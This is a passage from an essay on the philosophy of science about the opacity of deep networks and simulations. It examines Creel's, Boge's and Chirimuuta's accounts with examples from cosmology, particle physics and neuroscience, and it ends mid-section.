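Satellites supply better evidence than balloons. *BOOMERANG*, which describes the balloon telescope of that name, reports that the telescope's two data-storage computers each rebooted twice during a 259-hour flight over the Antarctic. It mentions cosmic rays as a concern but does not trace the reboots to them. *Planck early results. III. First assessment of the Low Frequency Instrument in-flight performance* (2011) reports that the output of single channels on the Planck satellite began to jump in August 2009 without any command from the ground.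 The team traced the jumps to single flipped bits in the circuit that sets the amplification, and presumed that cosmic rays had flipped them. It counted 38 jumps by the end of September 2010. In 13 of them, the signal went off the scale and the detector lost observing time. In five more, the compression software could not handle the altered signal.

The team recovered the data from the remaining 20 jumps by applying the correct amplification afterwards. To do this, they only needed to know which setting had been in force at the time of each jump. Engineers can also build hardware that corrects flipped bits itself. *Development of TRL5 Firmware for Tuning, Biasing, and Readout of Kilopixel TES Bolometer Arrays* (2022) describes electronics for a planned satellite, with a component that detects and corrects flips in part of a chip's configuration.

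Creel also includes the input data in the run. Some American courts use software that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the scores will be biased even when the algorithm and the code work as their designers intended. Discovering this bias requires knowing how the data were produced. This is a broad use of the word "run", since the police made those arrests years before anyone started the program.

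### Do the three forms come apart?

Creel claims that a person can have any of the three forms of transparency without the others. Most combinations are easy to find. Many programmers know which algorithm their language uses for sorting but have never seen the code. Someone could understand all of Planck's software without knowing that a bit had flipped. An engineer reading a memory log could notice the flipped bit without knowing what the software computes.

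The cosmology pipelines are a less clear case than they seem. A program with a coding error does not carry out the algorithm its developers intended. Until the pipelines' developers found the errors, they were therefore also mistaken about which algorithm the code was carrying out, so they lacked functional transparency too, at least strictly speaking.

It is harder to see how anyone could have structural transparency without functional transparency. If structural transparency is knowing how the code realises the algorithm, then it seems to require knowing the algorithm. Creel separates the two in reply to Humphreys, who expected that someone who could break a climate model down into acceptable steps would thereby gain its explicit algorithm. She rightly answers that one can always break a program into lines or functions, and that this often leaves it unclear how the program works overall.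 But she also says that structural transparency requires understanding how the code brings about the result, as well as being able to read it. Her argument shows that reading the code does not reveal the algorithm, but not that a person could understand the code and still not know the algorithm.

Creel's argument against Lenhard and Winsberg has a different weakness. They think a model is transparent when scientists can say how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures, which she regards as a version of structural transparency. She objects that scientists can trace a success to its source without understanding it. Her example is Ray Fair's 1978 work on American elections, which suggests that a strong economy gets the governing party re-elected. The economy accounts for the prediction's success, but the correlation does not explain why voters behave this way. That is true,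 but a model of this kind can be a short equation that anyone can read, so the example shows a gap in our knowledge of voters rather than of the model.

These objections matter less for the advice Creel draws from her account. She recommends working out which form of transparency a task requires and pursuing that one, even when full transparency is impossible. The advice is sound if some forms can be achieved without the others. The Planck team, for example, did not need to understand every line of its software to rescue the data from those 20 jumps.

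Creel offers her three forms of transparency as an answer to the pessimists. Humphreys thought that scientists must stop insisting on transparency where opacity is unavoidable, and Lenhard and Winsberg thought that the kind they wanted was impossible to obtain "by any method" for some climate models. Creel replies that giving up is premature, because scientists, programmers and the public all want transparency and are right to want it. Wanting transparency does not show that it is attainable, so her argument depends mostly on the division into three forms. That division gives her considerable support, but the two sides are also closer than they sound. Creel accepts that complex computation will always retain some opacity, and Humphreys never objected to learning what one can. Lenhard and Winsberg could add that her account does not restore the ability to say which sub-model is at fault, which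 they think climate science has lost.

### Networks and their two algorithms

A map of an ordinary program's components and their connections helps a reader see how the code works. Creel thinks such a map is of little use for a deep network, because the components are tiny, simple and very numerous. She grants that someone with the input and the weights could trace the response of every unit and predict the answer. In that sense, at least for smaller networks, one can know how the code realises the algorithm. But that person still would not know why the network classified an image correctly, how much each unit contributed, or why another network might show a different pattern of answers. Creel concludes that we know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned "algorithm" (her quotation marks) produces the result, so we lack functional transparency.

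This verdict fits the digit network well, but it does not fit easily with her definitions. How much each unit contributes to a result seems to be a question about structure. It is also strange to say that someone knows how a network realises an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is.

Part of the trouble is that the word "algorithm" is ambiguous. In another footnote, Creel concedes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. She says that functional transparency refers to both, and invites others to add finer distinctions where they help. The same ambiguity affects her other two forms of transparency, although she does not say so explicitly.

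| Form of transparency | Applied to training | Applied to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which rule adjusts the weights? | Which procedure leads from an image to an answer? |
| Structural | How does the training code carry out the rule? | How do the weights carry out the procedure? |
| Run | Which data, starting weights and hardware did this training use? | Which image and hardware did the network use this time? |

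"Algorithm" can mean either the procedure that trains a network or the one the trained network carries out, so people can seem to disagree when they don't. An engineer who wrote the gradient descent herself may call the digit network functionally transparent while a critic calls it functionally opaque, because she is talking about training and he is talking about the result. A bank that promised to disclose "the algorithm" behind its loan decisions could keep its word by publishing a page of training code, from which a rejected applicant would learn nothing. Creel can reasonably leave the finer distinctions to others, since her scheme covers computational systems in general, but in machine learning the difference between the two algorithms is the main source of the puzzle.

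### The dumbbells with arms

One of Creel's examples depends on which of the two algorithms is meant. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, wanted to check whether an image classifier at Google had learned the right features. They took an image of random noise and gradually changed it so that the network classified it more and more strongly as, say, a banana. They were searching for an image x that maximises S(x) − R(x), where S(x) is the network's score for "banana" and R(x) is a penalty for images that do not resemble natural ones, for example because neighbouring pixels are unrelated. The method did not work very well without such a constraint. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

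When Mordvintsev and colleagues did this for "dumbbell", the images contained dumbbells, but also the muscular arms of someone lifting them. They concluded that the network had failed to capture the essence of a dumbbell, and suggested that it might never have received a picture of one without an arm holding it.

Creel questions whether this was an error at all. People make dumbbells to lift them, so a lifting arm might belong to the concept, and calling the arms an artefact is partly a decision about what a concept should include. She still accepts that the method let the researchers discover something they probably would not have found by looking at correct classifications. She counts this as a gain in run transparency because the images revealed that arms were prevalent in the training pictures of dumbbells.

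This classification makes sense if the run is the training run. The training images were the input to that run, just as the arrest records were the input to the software that scores defendants. The classification also fits the usual remedy, which is to add pictures of dumbbells without arms and retrain.

But the images show what raises the network's score, not the training data. The researchers said "maybe" when they used the data to explain the images, and someone would have to look at the training pictures to confirm that explanation. The method requires only the trained network. It even works on the exclusive-or network, which has no training data because a person chose its weights. When the inputs are 0.2 and 0.3, the output is 0.5. Raising either input raises the output until the inputs reach 0.45 and 0.55, where the output is 1. After that, raising either one lowers it. This shows that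 the network responds only to the sum of its inputs, so two inputs of 0.5 produce the same output as a 1 and a 0. This is a fact about the procedure the network carries out, and nobody could learn it from the network's four correct answers.

The dumbbell images, then, seem to provide some functional transparency about the trained network and a clue about the training run. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a later article on the same family of methods, supports this reading, since it says that they show what a network or part of a network responds to. So does Creel's own statement that visualisation yields knowledge of both the training data and the trained algorithm. She also credits another method, LIME, with functional transparency because it lists the features that mattered to a single decision. If such a list counts as knowledge of the algorithm, a picture of the features seems to count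 as well.

This knowledge is only partial. The pictures suggest that arms count towards "dumbbell", but they don't show how much, or whether an arm alone would be enough. One could test this by giving the network pictures of arms without dumbbells and of dumbbells on a rack, but Mordvintsev and colleagues do not report such a test.

### When nobody wrote the algorithm

In ordinary programming, the line between algorithm and code is clear because the algorithm usually comes first. The Dark Energy Survey team could identify coding errors because it had equations to check the code against. A trained network has no such prior description. If it classifies a 7 as a 1, its multiplications are still correct, and its weights don't violate a plan because no one specified them in advance.

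Creel discusses genetic programming, which lies between the two. A computer generates many small programs, keeps those that do best at a task, and repeatedly mutates and recombines them. Nobody writes the winning program, and it may be too long and unintuitive for people to understand, but it still has instructions that someone can read to look for an algorithm. With a neural network, it isn't obvious what the code is. The software that runs the digit network is a few lines that multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero, and the same lines would run any other network with the same layout. If these lines are the code, then the algorithm they realise is just "multiply, add and replace", which everyone knows, and functional transparency is trivial. Creel clearly means more than that, so she must treat the weights as part of the code, and the algorithm as some higher-level description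 of what the weights do.

This is a sensible way to preserve the distinction, but it raises a new difficulty. Poole and Mackworth's small network contains a superfluous weight of 0.228. If a programmer had written the network to carry out a known procedure, one could call that number a harmless leftover in the code. Since nobody did, it is unclear whether the number belongs to the algorithm or only to the way these particular weights realise it. Kludges already blur this line in climate models, which people wrote with theories in mind. The line is harder to draw in a trained network, because none of its weights has a theoretical motivation.

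Greif notes that writers on AI sometimes call a model's computational elements opaque and sometimes the model itself. Creel's distinction between algorithm and code could separate these two uses, provided we can tell when two sets of weights carry out the same algorithm. Programmers can usually settle whether two hand-written programs do so by pointing to a description that both follow. Creel offers no test for networks, and without one it is unclear what a person with functional transparency about a network would know.

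## Boge's account: how a network learned and what it learned

Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, starts from the data rather than the algorithm. In 2022 he argued that people can be ignorant of two things about a network's training: how the network changed its function in response to the data, and which features of the data it learned to use. He cares most about the second, because those features may be clues to how the world works. He thinks scientists cannot identify them just by inspecting the weights.

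### Weights without assigned meanings

Boge contrasts a trained network with an ordinary mathematical model, the damped oscillator. One equation describes many things that swing back and forth with shrinking swings:

d²X/dt² + γ·dX/dt + ω²·X = 0

For a ball hanging from a spring, X is the ball's distance from its resting position, t is time, γ reflects friction and ω reflects the stiffness of the spring. If a scientist gives the symbols new meanings, the same equation can describe the concentration of a chemical around a baseline or the size of a population. These meanings make the equation useful for reasoning. If friction is weak enough for the ball to swing, the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−γt/2), so doubling γ halves the time they take to shrink to half their size. Someone who knows that γ stands for friction can therefore predict that the swings would shrink faster in thicker air.

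Boge's example is the exclusive-or network. Its users may read the inputs as true or false statements, as currents in a circuit, or as events that do or don't happen, and the meaning of the output changes accordingly. The weights need no new interpretation, because in general nobody gives a network's weights a meaning in the first place. Boge holds that the interpretation of a trained network comes entirely from how people conceptualised its inputs and outputs. He calls such a model instrumental, in the sense that most of its parts need not mean anything for it to predict well.

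A model can be unrealistic without being instrumental in this sense. In 1971 Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with black and white pieces on a board, which move when too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even modest preferences produce segregated neighbourhoods. Cities are not chessboards, but each piece stands for a household and the rule for moving stands for a preference, so the model offers a possible explanation. The Rydberg formula, by contrast, is accurate but poor in content. It gives the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits:

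1/λ = R(1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

With n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 3, the result is about 656 nanometres, hydrogen's red line. The formula fits the lines but doesn't explain them, as Niels Bohr's model of the atom later did. Boge counts such formulas as instrumental too, at least on some readings. But anyone can see how λ changes with n₂, so the Rydberg formula isn't opaque. A lack of content therefore isn't enough to make a model opaque.

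A referee of Boge's article objected that weights and units do not always lack content. Units in image networks respond to identifiable things such as edges and hues, so perhaps the network has developed its own internal model. Boge answers that models are tools that conscious agents use, and that a network is not such an agent. He thinks the internal model does not exist unless scientists construct it themselves.

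This answer implies, strangely, that two networks with identical weights can differ in what their hidden units mean. In the hand-made exclusive-or network, h2 means "both inputs are 1" because the designer intended it to. If gradient descent happened to arrive at exactly the same weights, h2 would mean nothing until somebody noticed what it did. One can accept this, just as a stick in the ground becomes a sundial only when someone uses it to tell the time. But then the trained network lacks content only because scientists have not yet worked out what its units do, and they could remedy this by studying the weights. Boge agrees that people can assign meanings to hidden units. His claim is best understood to be that training does not supply these meanings, so scientists have to find them afterwards.

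Raez (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, reviews methods for identifying concepts in hidden layers. He finds evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, but concludes that our ability to identify the concepts is severely limited.

Designers can also build some meaning in from the start. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic deep networks do not meet the conditions for scientific representation, partly because scientists skip the interpretive work that normally establishes it. But it allows that theoretically motivated constraints on a network's architecture can supply some of this interpretation indirectly. For example, if physicists design a network so that its predictions must conserve energy, at least one part of the design has an assigned meaning. Boge's claim fits such a network less well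 than it fits the digit network.

### Three steps from data to understanding

Boge thinks scientists can still use a network that is an instrumental model to understand mechanisms if they take three steps. They conceptualise the inputs and outputs before training, then establish what the trained model represents in terms of those concepts, and connect this to the mechanisms using background knowledge.

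His main example is particle physics. A detector's electronics produce a stream of bytes, which physicists interpret as energy that particles left in parts of the detector. They assemble these deposits into tracks and assign each track a type of particle and a momentum. They also define collisions that produced the particle they are looking for as "signal" and the others as "background". All this belongs to the first step. A network trained on labelled collisions can then estimate how much more likely a collision is if the particle exists than if it does not. Physicists know that the output represents this ratio because they know what the labels mean. If the real data contain more signal-like collisions than the background should produce, physical theory allows them to treat the excess as evidence of the particle.

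A climate modeller has some conception of oceans and clouds before writing any code for a computer simulation, whereas the builder of a network starts with a conception of the data and has to connect it to oceans and clouds later. Sullivan holds that uncertainty about this connection, rather than opacity, prevents understanding. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge replies that this does not go far enough, because it is also unclear what information the network has extracted from the data.

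### How-opacity and what-opacity

A network is how-opaque when it is unclear how it changes its function in response to data, and what-opaque when it is unclear which features of the data it has learned to use. Boge regards these as two dimensions of one opacity because both concern training.

Boge considers how-opacity continuous with the opacity of simulations, and suggests that it may include all three of Creel's forms, above all the functional one. He doubts that it does much harm to our understanding of the world. We can learn about segregation from Schelling's model without knowing which programming language it was written in. What-opacity does more harm, because it hides the features that make the predictions succeed, and scientists often need these for an explanation.

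Boge proposes that two features of a process's opacity are independent if people can address them with disjoint sets of variables that refer to distinct features of the process. Variables such as weights, layers and activation functions describe the method, while variables such as the masses of particles or the shapes in an image describe the task. Boge grants that many studies use both kinds. To show that how-opacity and what-opacity are independent, he needs only one study that reduces how-opacity without task variables and one that reduces what-opacity without method variables.

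### What deep networks find in simulated collisions

*Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014) gives the first sign that networks pick up features nobody gave them. Baldi and his colleagues simulated two types of proton collision, called signal and background. In the signal, a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson decays in stages into two W bosons and two bottom quarks. In the background, a pair of top quarks decays into the same particles, so a classifier has to tell signal from background by how the particles move.

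Each collision comes with 21 low-level features, mainly the momenta of the observed particles. Physicists know which intermediate particles to expect, and from the low-level features they calculate seven high-level ones, the invariant masses of those particles. If a particle decays into B and C, its mass m (in units where the speed of light is 1) follows from their energies and momenta:

m² = (E_B + E_C)² − |p_B + p_C|²

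Suppose two very light particles, each with an energy of 500 GeV, fly in opposite directions. Their momenta cancel, and the mass m is 1,000 GeV. If they fly in the same direction, their momenta add and m is nearly zero. The energies are the same in both cases, so a classifier can find the mass only by combining energies and directions in a nonlinear way.

Baldi and colleagues tested three methods on 500,000 simulated collisions: boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees; networks with one hidden layer; and deep networks with 300 units in each hidden layer. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, the measure Wu and Zhang reported for their face classifier. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

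| Method | Low-level features | High-level features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| One hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

Adding the physicists' high-level features to the low-level ones raised the one-layer network's score by 0.083 but the deep network's by only 0.005. Baldi and colleagues conclude that deep networks automatically discover the insight contained in the high-level features. Extra width did not have the same effect as depth, since a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units reached only 0.790 on the low-level features.

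The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. When the high-level features add almost nothing, the network must already have most of the useful information they contain, though it need not have calculated any masses. Baldi and colleagues separately trained networks to compute the seven high-level features. The mean squared error was 0.0815 for a five-layer network and 0.0885 for one hidden layer, compared with 0.1468 for linear regression. This shows that a network can approximate the masses, but the classifying network may not have done so. One hidden layer was nearly as accurate as five layers, so deep networks may have an advantage because they have further layers in which to use such quantities.

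The deep network scored 0.880 without the physicists' seven features and only 0.800 with those features alone, so it also learned something the physicists had not put into them. Baldi and colleagues looked at which collisions the network accepted when they set the threshold to reject 90% of the background. Many had masses near the values expected for the signal, but some had masses further away. They suggest that the network had found ways to pick out signal even where background dominates. Those ways remain unknown, which makes this a better example of what-opacity than the rediscovered masses.

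The size of the effect depends on the task. In a second benchmark, which involved hypothetical supersymmetric particles, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.867 on the low-level features and the deep network scored 0.872. With all the features, the scores were 0.875 and 0.876. Boge's claim that the other methods depended heavily on the high-level features is true only of the Higgs benchmark.

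### Taking a quantity out of the data

A more direct test is to remove a physical quantity from the data and see whether a network can still learn the task. Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, call this data planing, after the woodworking technique. To plane away mass, they weight each collision in inverse proportion to how common its mass is. If 300 signal collisions have masses near 1,000 GeV and 100 have masses near 900 GeV, each of the 300 counts a third as much as each of the 100. They weight the background collisions in the same way, so that every mass is equally common in both classes and can't be used to tell them apart. Then they train a new network on the weighted data.

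Chang and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical particle called Z′, with a mass of 1,000 GeV, which decays into an electron and a positron. The background consists of photons that produce the same pair. The team simulated a million collisions and gave the networks only the energies and momenta of the two particles. The deep network had three hidden layers of 50 units, and the linear one had none.

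In one version, Z′ interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, and theory implies that only mass distinguishes signal from background. The deep network scored 0.989 on the original data and 0.494 after planing, which is no better than guessing.

In the other version, Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles. After Chang and colleagues planed away mass, the linear network still scored 0.627, so some other difference remained. They inspected the planed distributions and noticed a difference in rapidity, which measures how strongly a particle moves along the beam. The electron's rapidity was usually larger in magnitude than the positron's. This difference correlated at 0.90 with the linear network's output before the final step. When they planed away both mass and the rapidity difference, the linear network scored 0.524 and the deep network 0.532.

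Boge thinks this study addresses only what-opacity, because it identifies the important quantities without following how the network changed during training. In his later article, he says that the network's failure once this information is erased indicates that it "must have independently discovered those relevant quantities itself". That goes too far, because Chang and colleagues train a new network each time. The new network's failure shows that the modified data contain no usable difference, but it doesn't show what the original network had computed. In the version where only mass matters, the original network must have relied on something related to mass. But to sort the collisions well, it only needed to register how close the mass was to 1,000 GeV, and could have treated 900 and 1,100 GeV alike.

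Chang and colleagues are more careful, saying that they do not recover the network's functional form. They illustrate this with a network of ten hidden units that learned to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The network drew a roughly circular boundary, but nothing in an ordinary network of this kind shows that the boundary is a circle. Planing can show which information separates the classes, but not the form in which a network uses it.

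### Two phases of training

Boge's example of a study that addresses how-opacity alone is *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017). It measures how much information each layer carries about the input and about the correct answer, using mutual information, which counts in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the exclusive-or network, the four equally likely inputs amount to two bits. The hidden layer has the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it preserves only 1.5 bits about the input, but it preserves the whole bit needed for the answer.

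The networks in the study had 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns, and up to seven hidden layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 of them from different random starting weights. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the answers. From roughly the 350th pass, they slowly lost information about the inputs, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby call compression. They attributed compression to the random fluctuations that come from estimating each slope from a small batch of examples. They believed compression was largely responsible for the networks' success on new cases.

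Later work undermined this as a general account of learning. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) found that compression depends mainly on the fixed function φ in each unit. Compression appears with functions that level off at both ends, such as the one Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used, but not with the widely used max(z, 0). Saxe and colleagues saw no evident causal link between compression and success on new cases. They also reproduced compression while computing every slope from the whole data set, so random batches cannot be its cause.

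The correction has met with objections. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts that a response to Saxe and colleagues accused them of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks with max(z, 0) compress only sometimes, and that several other functions that do not level off at both ends do lead to compression.

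Boge knows of Saxe and colleagues' criticism and says it doesn't affect his argument. He is largely right, because he needs only that it be possible to study how networks learn without mentioning what the data are about. Saxe and colleagues' work supports this at least as well as the original study, since their main variable is the function φ. But if Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave the wrong explanation of compression, their study reduced how-opacity less than it first seemed to.

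### Do disjoint methods show independent problems?

Boge's two model studies do not separate their variables as clearly as he says. Chang and colleagues compared networks with no hidden layers to networks with three to find out whether the remaining information was linear. The number of layers is a feature of the method, not the physics. Boge could reply that this comparison was unnecessary, because the deep network alone would have been enough to show that mass was important.

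The two problems could be connected even if they had no variables in common. An engineer can study the pressure of a gas with a gauge, and a physicist can study the speeds of its molecules. They share no variables, yet the motion of the molecules determines the pressure. Similarly, training determines the weights, and the weights determine which features of an input affect the answer. Someone who fully understood why training changed each weight as it did would presumably also know which features of the data were responsible.

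The studies do show that people can make progress on one problem without making progress on the other, which is enough for many practical purposes. For example, a physicist can investigate whether mass matters without a theory of gradient descent. But Boge notes that reducing how-opacity first sometimes helps, because some methods for finding the important parts of an input use the network's weights.

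One gap in understanding does not fit easily into either dimension. Suppose someone knows how gradient descent trained the network that separates points by a circle, and that distance from the centre is the feature that matters. This person may still not know how the ten hidden units combine the two coordinates into a roughly circular boundary. Creel would call this a lack of functional transparency about the trained network. Boge's definition of how-opacity excludes it because the definition concerns changes during training. He also remarks that how-opacity may include all of Creel's forms. That would include this case, but how-opacity would then cover more than how the network learned.

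### Is what-opacity unique to deep networks?

Boge claims that what-opacity has no counterpart in simulations or other scientific models. In a simulation, he says, the algorithm contains whatever makes the starting values lead to a certain result, and people wrote the algorithm. A deep network instead takes its discriminating features from the data.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard doubts that what-opacity separates deep networks from other learning methods. He distinguishes opacity about why a model gives its outputs from opacity about how training produced its parameters. People commonly attribute the first kind to kernel support vector machines and stacked ensembles too. A kernel support vector machine classifies a new case by its similarity to selected training examples, and a stacked ensemble feeds the predictions of several models into another model. Søgaard concludes that if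 what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ subtly from the opacity people find in these methods.

It is hard to see what the difference could be. A kernel support vector machine can also learn a circular boundary from a list of coordinates, and we can ask which feature of the points it used. Planing would work just as well on it, since the method changes only the data and then trains a new classifier. We can ask the same question about boosted decision trees, which Baldi and colleagues used as a conventional alternative to deep learning.

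Boge could defend the weaker claim that deep networks find more of these hidden features. The Higgs results support this claim, but the nearly equal scores on the supersymmetry benchmark show that it does not hold for every task. What-opacity would then belong to flexible learning methods in general, and deep networks would often have more of it. Simulations may also have some what-opacity, because modellers who tune a parameter until the output fits the observations may not know which feature of the observations the final value reflects.

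Boge's later article calls what-opacity "unique to AI systems", a broader category than deep networks. It also reports work with Paul Grünke on the *depth* of opacity, which adds a fundamental kind to Humphreys's ordinary and essential opacity. Opacity is fundamental when nobody can know all the relevant elements. Boge says all three depths can occur without AI. Measuring instruments are one source of opacity, because even their manufacturers only partly know how they work in detail, and combining parts from several manufacturers adds uncertainty.

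Boge also argues that complexity is not the only cause of opacity. Even in networks small enough to inspect completely, it is not clear at first what each unit contributes. Poole and Mackworth's network with two hidden units supports this. These comparisons make AI look less exceptional than his original article did, but they do not contradict it, because a new dimension of opacity is not necessarily a deeper one.

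### Discovery without concepts

Chang and colleagues chose the physics of their simulated particle collisions, so they already knew that mass was worth removing. Scientists often lack this advantage in real research. If a network found a new kind of event, they might not know which quantity to test.

Boge thinks this danger is greatest in unsupervised learning, where the network receives no labels. In supervised learning, a label such as "signal" comes from physicists' idea of what they are looking for, which helps them interpret the result. An autoencoder works without such an idea. It learns to compress each collision into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. After training, it reconstructs common kinds of collision well, so a large error marks a collision as unusual. Boge cites a benchmark by Farina, Nakai and Shih in which an autoencoder detected anomalies even when its training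 data contained some, as long as there were not too many.

Boge's "deep learning predicament" arises when four conditions coincide: scientists are exploring without much guidance from theory, they use an unsupervised network, it predicts something unexpected, and understanding the discovery requires radically new concepts. The scientists would then have an accurate prediction from a model whose weights have no assigned meaning, and they might not recognise the features behind it. Familiar concepts might lead them to misinterpret the model at Boge's second step, and the third step would fail because they would lack the necessary background knowledge.

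Particle physics is a plausible setting for this predicament, since its standard theory leaves out gravity and dark matter and physicists do not agree on what should replace it. New concepts can also take a long time to form, as when Michael Faraday needed about two decades to develop his idea of magnetic lines of force. Boge does not claim that the predicament must arise, even when all four conditions hold.

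Scientists made discoveries they could not explain long before they had neural networks. When physicists found the muon, an unexpected heavier relative of the electron, Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" Physicists still knew what had surprised them, because they could describe the particle's behaviour in familiar terms. An autoencoder's error score contains no such description, but physicists would still have the flagged collisions and could study them in other ways. Chang and colleagues found the rapidity difference by looking at plots after the networks' scores had shown that something remained. They also propose systematically testing a large set of physical quantities to see which one lowers performance most. Such a search could reveal that a quantity nobody had suspected is important, but only if that quantity was in the set.

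Boge (2024) develops the idea further in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. He suggests that deep networks can contain substructures that occasionally give them abilities like those that concepts give human reasoners. He calls these substructures functional concept proxies, a term that does not imply that the network understands anything. The problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. An actually smart Hans would succeed for a good reason that people could not recognise. For example, a network might have a proxy for a real feature of the data for which researchers have no concept.

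Physicists cannot tell from a high score which kind of Hans a network is. Collisions may look unusual because they produced a new particle, because the detector was faulty, or because the simulation used for training contained an error. Physicists can test some of these possibilities with another detector or a different simulation, even if they don't know what the network responded to. If the anomaly persists, they have good reason to believe it is real, but they still have to find the concept that would explain it.

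## Chirimuuta's account: accurate models that scientists cannot reason with

Chirimuuta argues that scientists could know exactly which function a network has learned and still be unable to reason with it. Her cases come from neuroscience, where researchers build mathematical models to predict the activity of brain cells. Between the 1980s and the 2010s, these models became much more accurate but, in her view, less useful for understanding the brain.

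### Predicting without calculating

Her standard comes from two philosophers of science, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In 2005 they argued that an oracle that predicts every observation correctly without revealing how would not count as a scientific theory. Scientists, they said, want to grasp how predictions arise and to develop a feeling for what a theory implies in a concrete situation. A theory that lets them do this is *intelligible*. On de Regt's criterion, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

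De Regt's criterion is close to Feynman's test, which Gao and Ganguli applied to artificial networks, but it also depends on the scientists and their context. The same theory can therefore be intelligible to an experienced engineer and not to a student. De Regt had physics in mind, where scientists use a general theory to build models of particular systems. Computational neuroscientists separate theories from models less strictly, and Chirimuuta applies the criterion to the models themselves.

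### Three decoders for the motor cortex

The motor cortex is a region of the brain that helps control movement. Surgeons can implant electrodes there and connect them to a computer, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to move. A program called a decoder translates the neurons' activity into movement.

The oldest decoder Chirimuuta discusses is the population vector algorithm, which Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner published in 1986. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction, and that its firing rate r depends on the angle between this direction and the intended one:

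r = b + m·cos(angle)

Here b is the neuron's baseline rate and m is the most its rate can rise above b. To decode a movement, one draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the neuron's rate above baseline, and adds up the arrows.

Suppose a neuron that prefers "down" fires 30 spikes a second above its baseline, and one that prefers "left" fires 10 above. The arrows add up to 30 down and 10 left, so the predicted movement is about 18 degrees to the left of straight down (the angle whose tangent is 10/30). If "up" and "right" neurons with the same m followed the formula, they would fire 30 and 10 below their baselines. Including them would double both totals but leave the direction unchanged.

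Anyone can see without calculating that the movement would swing further left if the "left" neuron fired harder, or that it would point straight left if the "down" neuron fell back to its baseline. The algorithm is therefore highly intelligible by de Regt's criterion.

The algorithm also wrongly assumes that typical neurons in the motor cortex follow the cosine rule and that their preferred directions are spread evenly. An uneven spread biases the result. If the electrodes picked up two "down" neurons and one "left" neuron, for example, the arrows would add up to 60 down and 10 left, and the angle would shrink to about 9 degrees. Chirimuuta cites a finding by Koyama and colleagues that real-time use compensates for this bias, presumably because users see the cursor drift and correct it.

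Noise is a further problem, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time a person intends the same movement. A decoder that follows every reading therefore makes the cursor jitter. In 2006 Wu and colleagues introduced a decoder that uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the movement and corrects it part of the way towards each new reading. Suppose the running estimate is 10 centimetres a second to the left and the new reading is 18. If the new reading has a weight of one quarter, the new estimate is 10 + ¼ × (18 − 10), or 12 centimetres a second. The noisier the recordings, the smaller the weight. The arithmetic is longer than before, but the relation between firing and movement is still linear, and a scientist can still foresee which way a change will move the cursor.

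In 2012, Sussillo and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network, in which feedback loops carry information from one moment to the next, to associate neural activity with intended movements. They made no assumptions about what the neurons encode. They took this approach because the relation between motor cortex activity and arm movement is probably nonlinear, which limits what a Kalman filter can do. Users reached their targets sooner with the network than with a standard Kalman filter. In 2016, the group compared a recurrent network with the best Kalman filter then available. The network produced faster and more accurate movements and was less affected by changes in the neurons from day to day. It could also learn from months of varied recordings, which linear decoders tend to fit poorly.

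Chirimuuta does not report the size of these gains. The ranking is enough for her argument, but anyone deciding whether to give up an intelligible decoder would want to know how many seconds the network saves. She also notes that in 2020 the networks had not yet been proven in patients' everyday use, partly because they need a lot of computing power and patients need a portable device.

Without running the network, its builders cannot predict how its output would change if the "left" neuron fired more.

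### The same trend in vision

Early models of neurons in the retina and the primary visual cortex were as easy to reason with as the population vector. In these models, a neuron adds up the light in one part of its visual field, subtracts the light in another, and converts the result into a firing rate, so more light in the first part means more firing. The models predicted responses to dots and bars of light fairly well but failed on photographs and films. A second generation added simple formulas for how neurons affect one another but still fell short on natural images.

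McIntosh and colleagues (2016) trained convolutional networks, the type that had transformed image recognition, on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of film showing either natural scenes or random flicker. The networks predicted responses to new images. Even a network trained only on flicker made fairly good predictions for natural scenes, which earlier models could not do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) trained similar networks on neurons in the primary visual cortex and outperformed the best second-generation models. Chirimuuta says the problem of predicting responses to natural images is solved. This seems premature, since researchers have kept building larger models for the same purpose.

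Cadena and colleagues wrote that deep learning had made it possible to "learn" much more complex models of neural responses. Chirimuuta asks who is doing the learning, since it is the network that acquires the function, not the scientists.

### What made the old models intelligible

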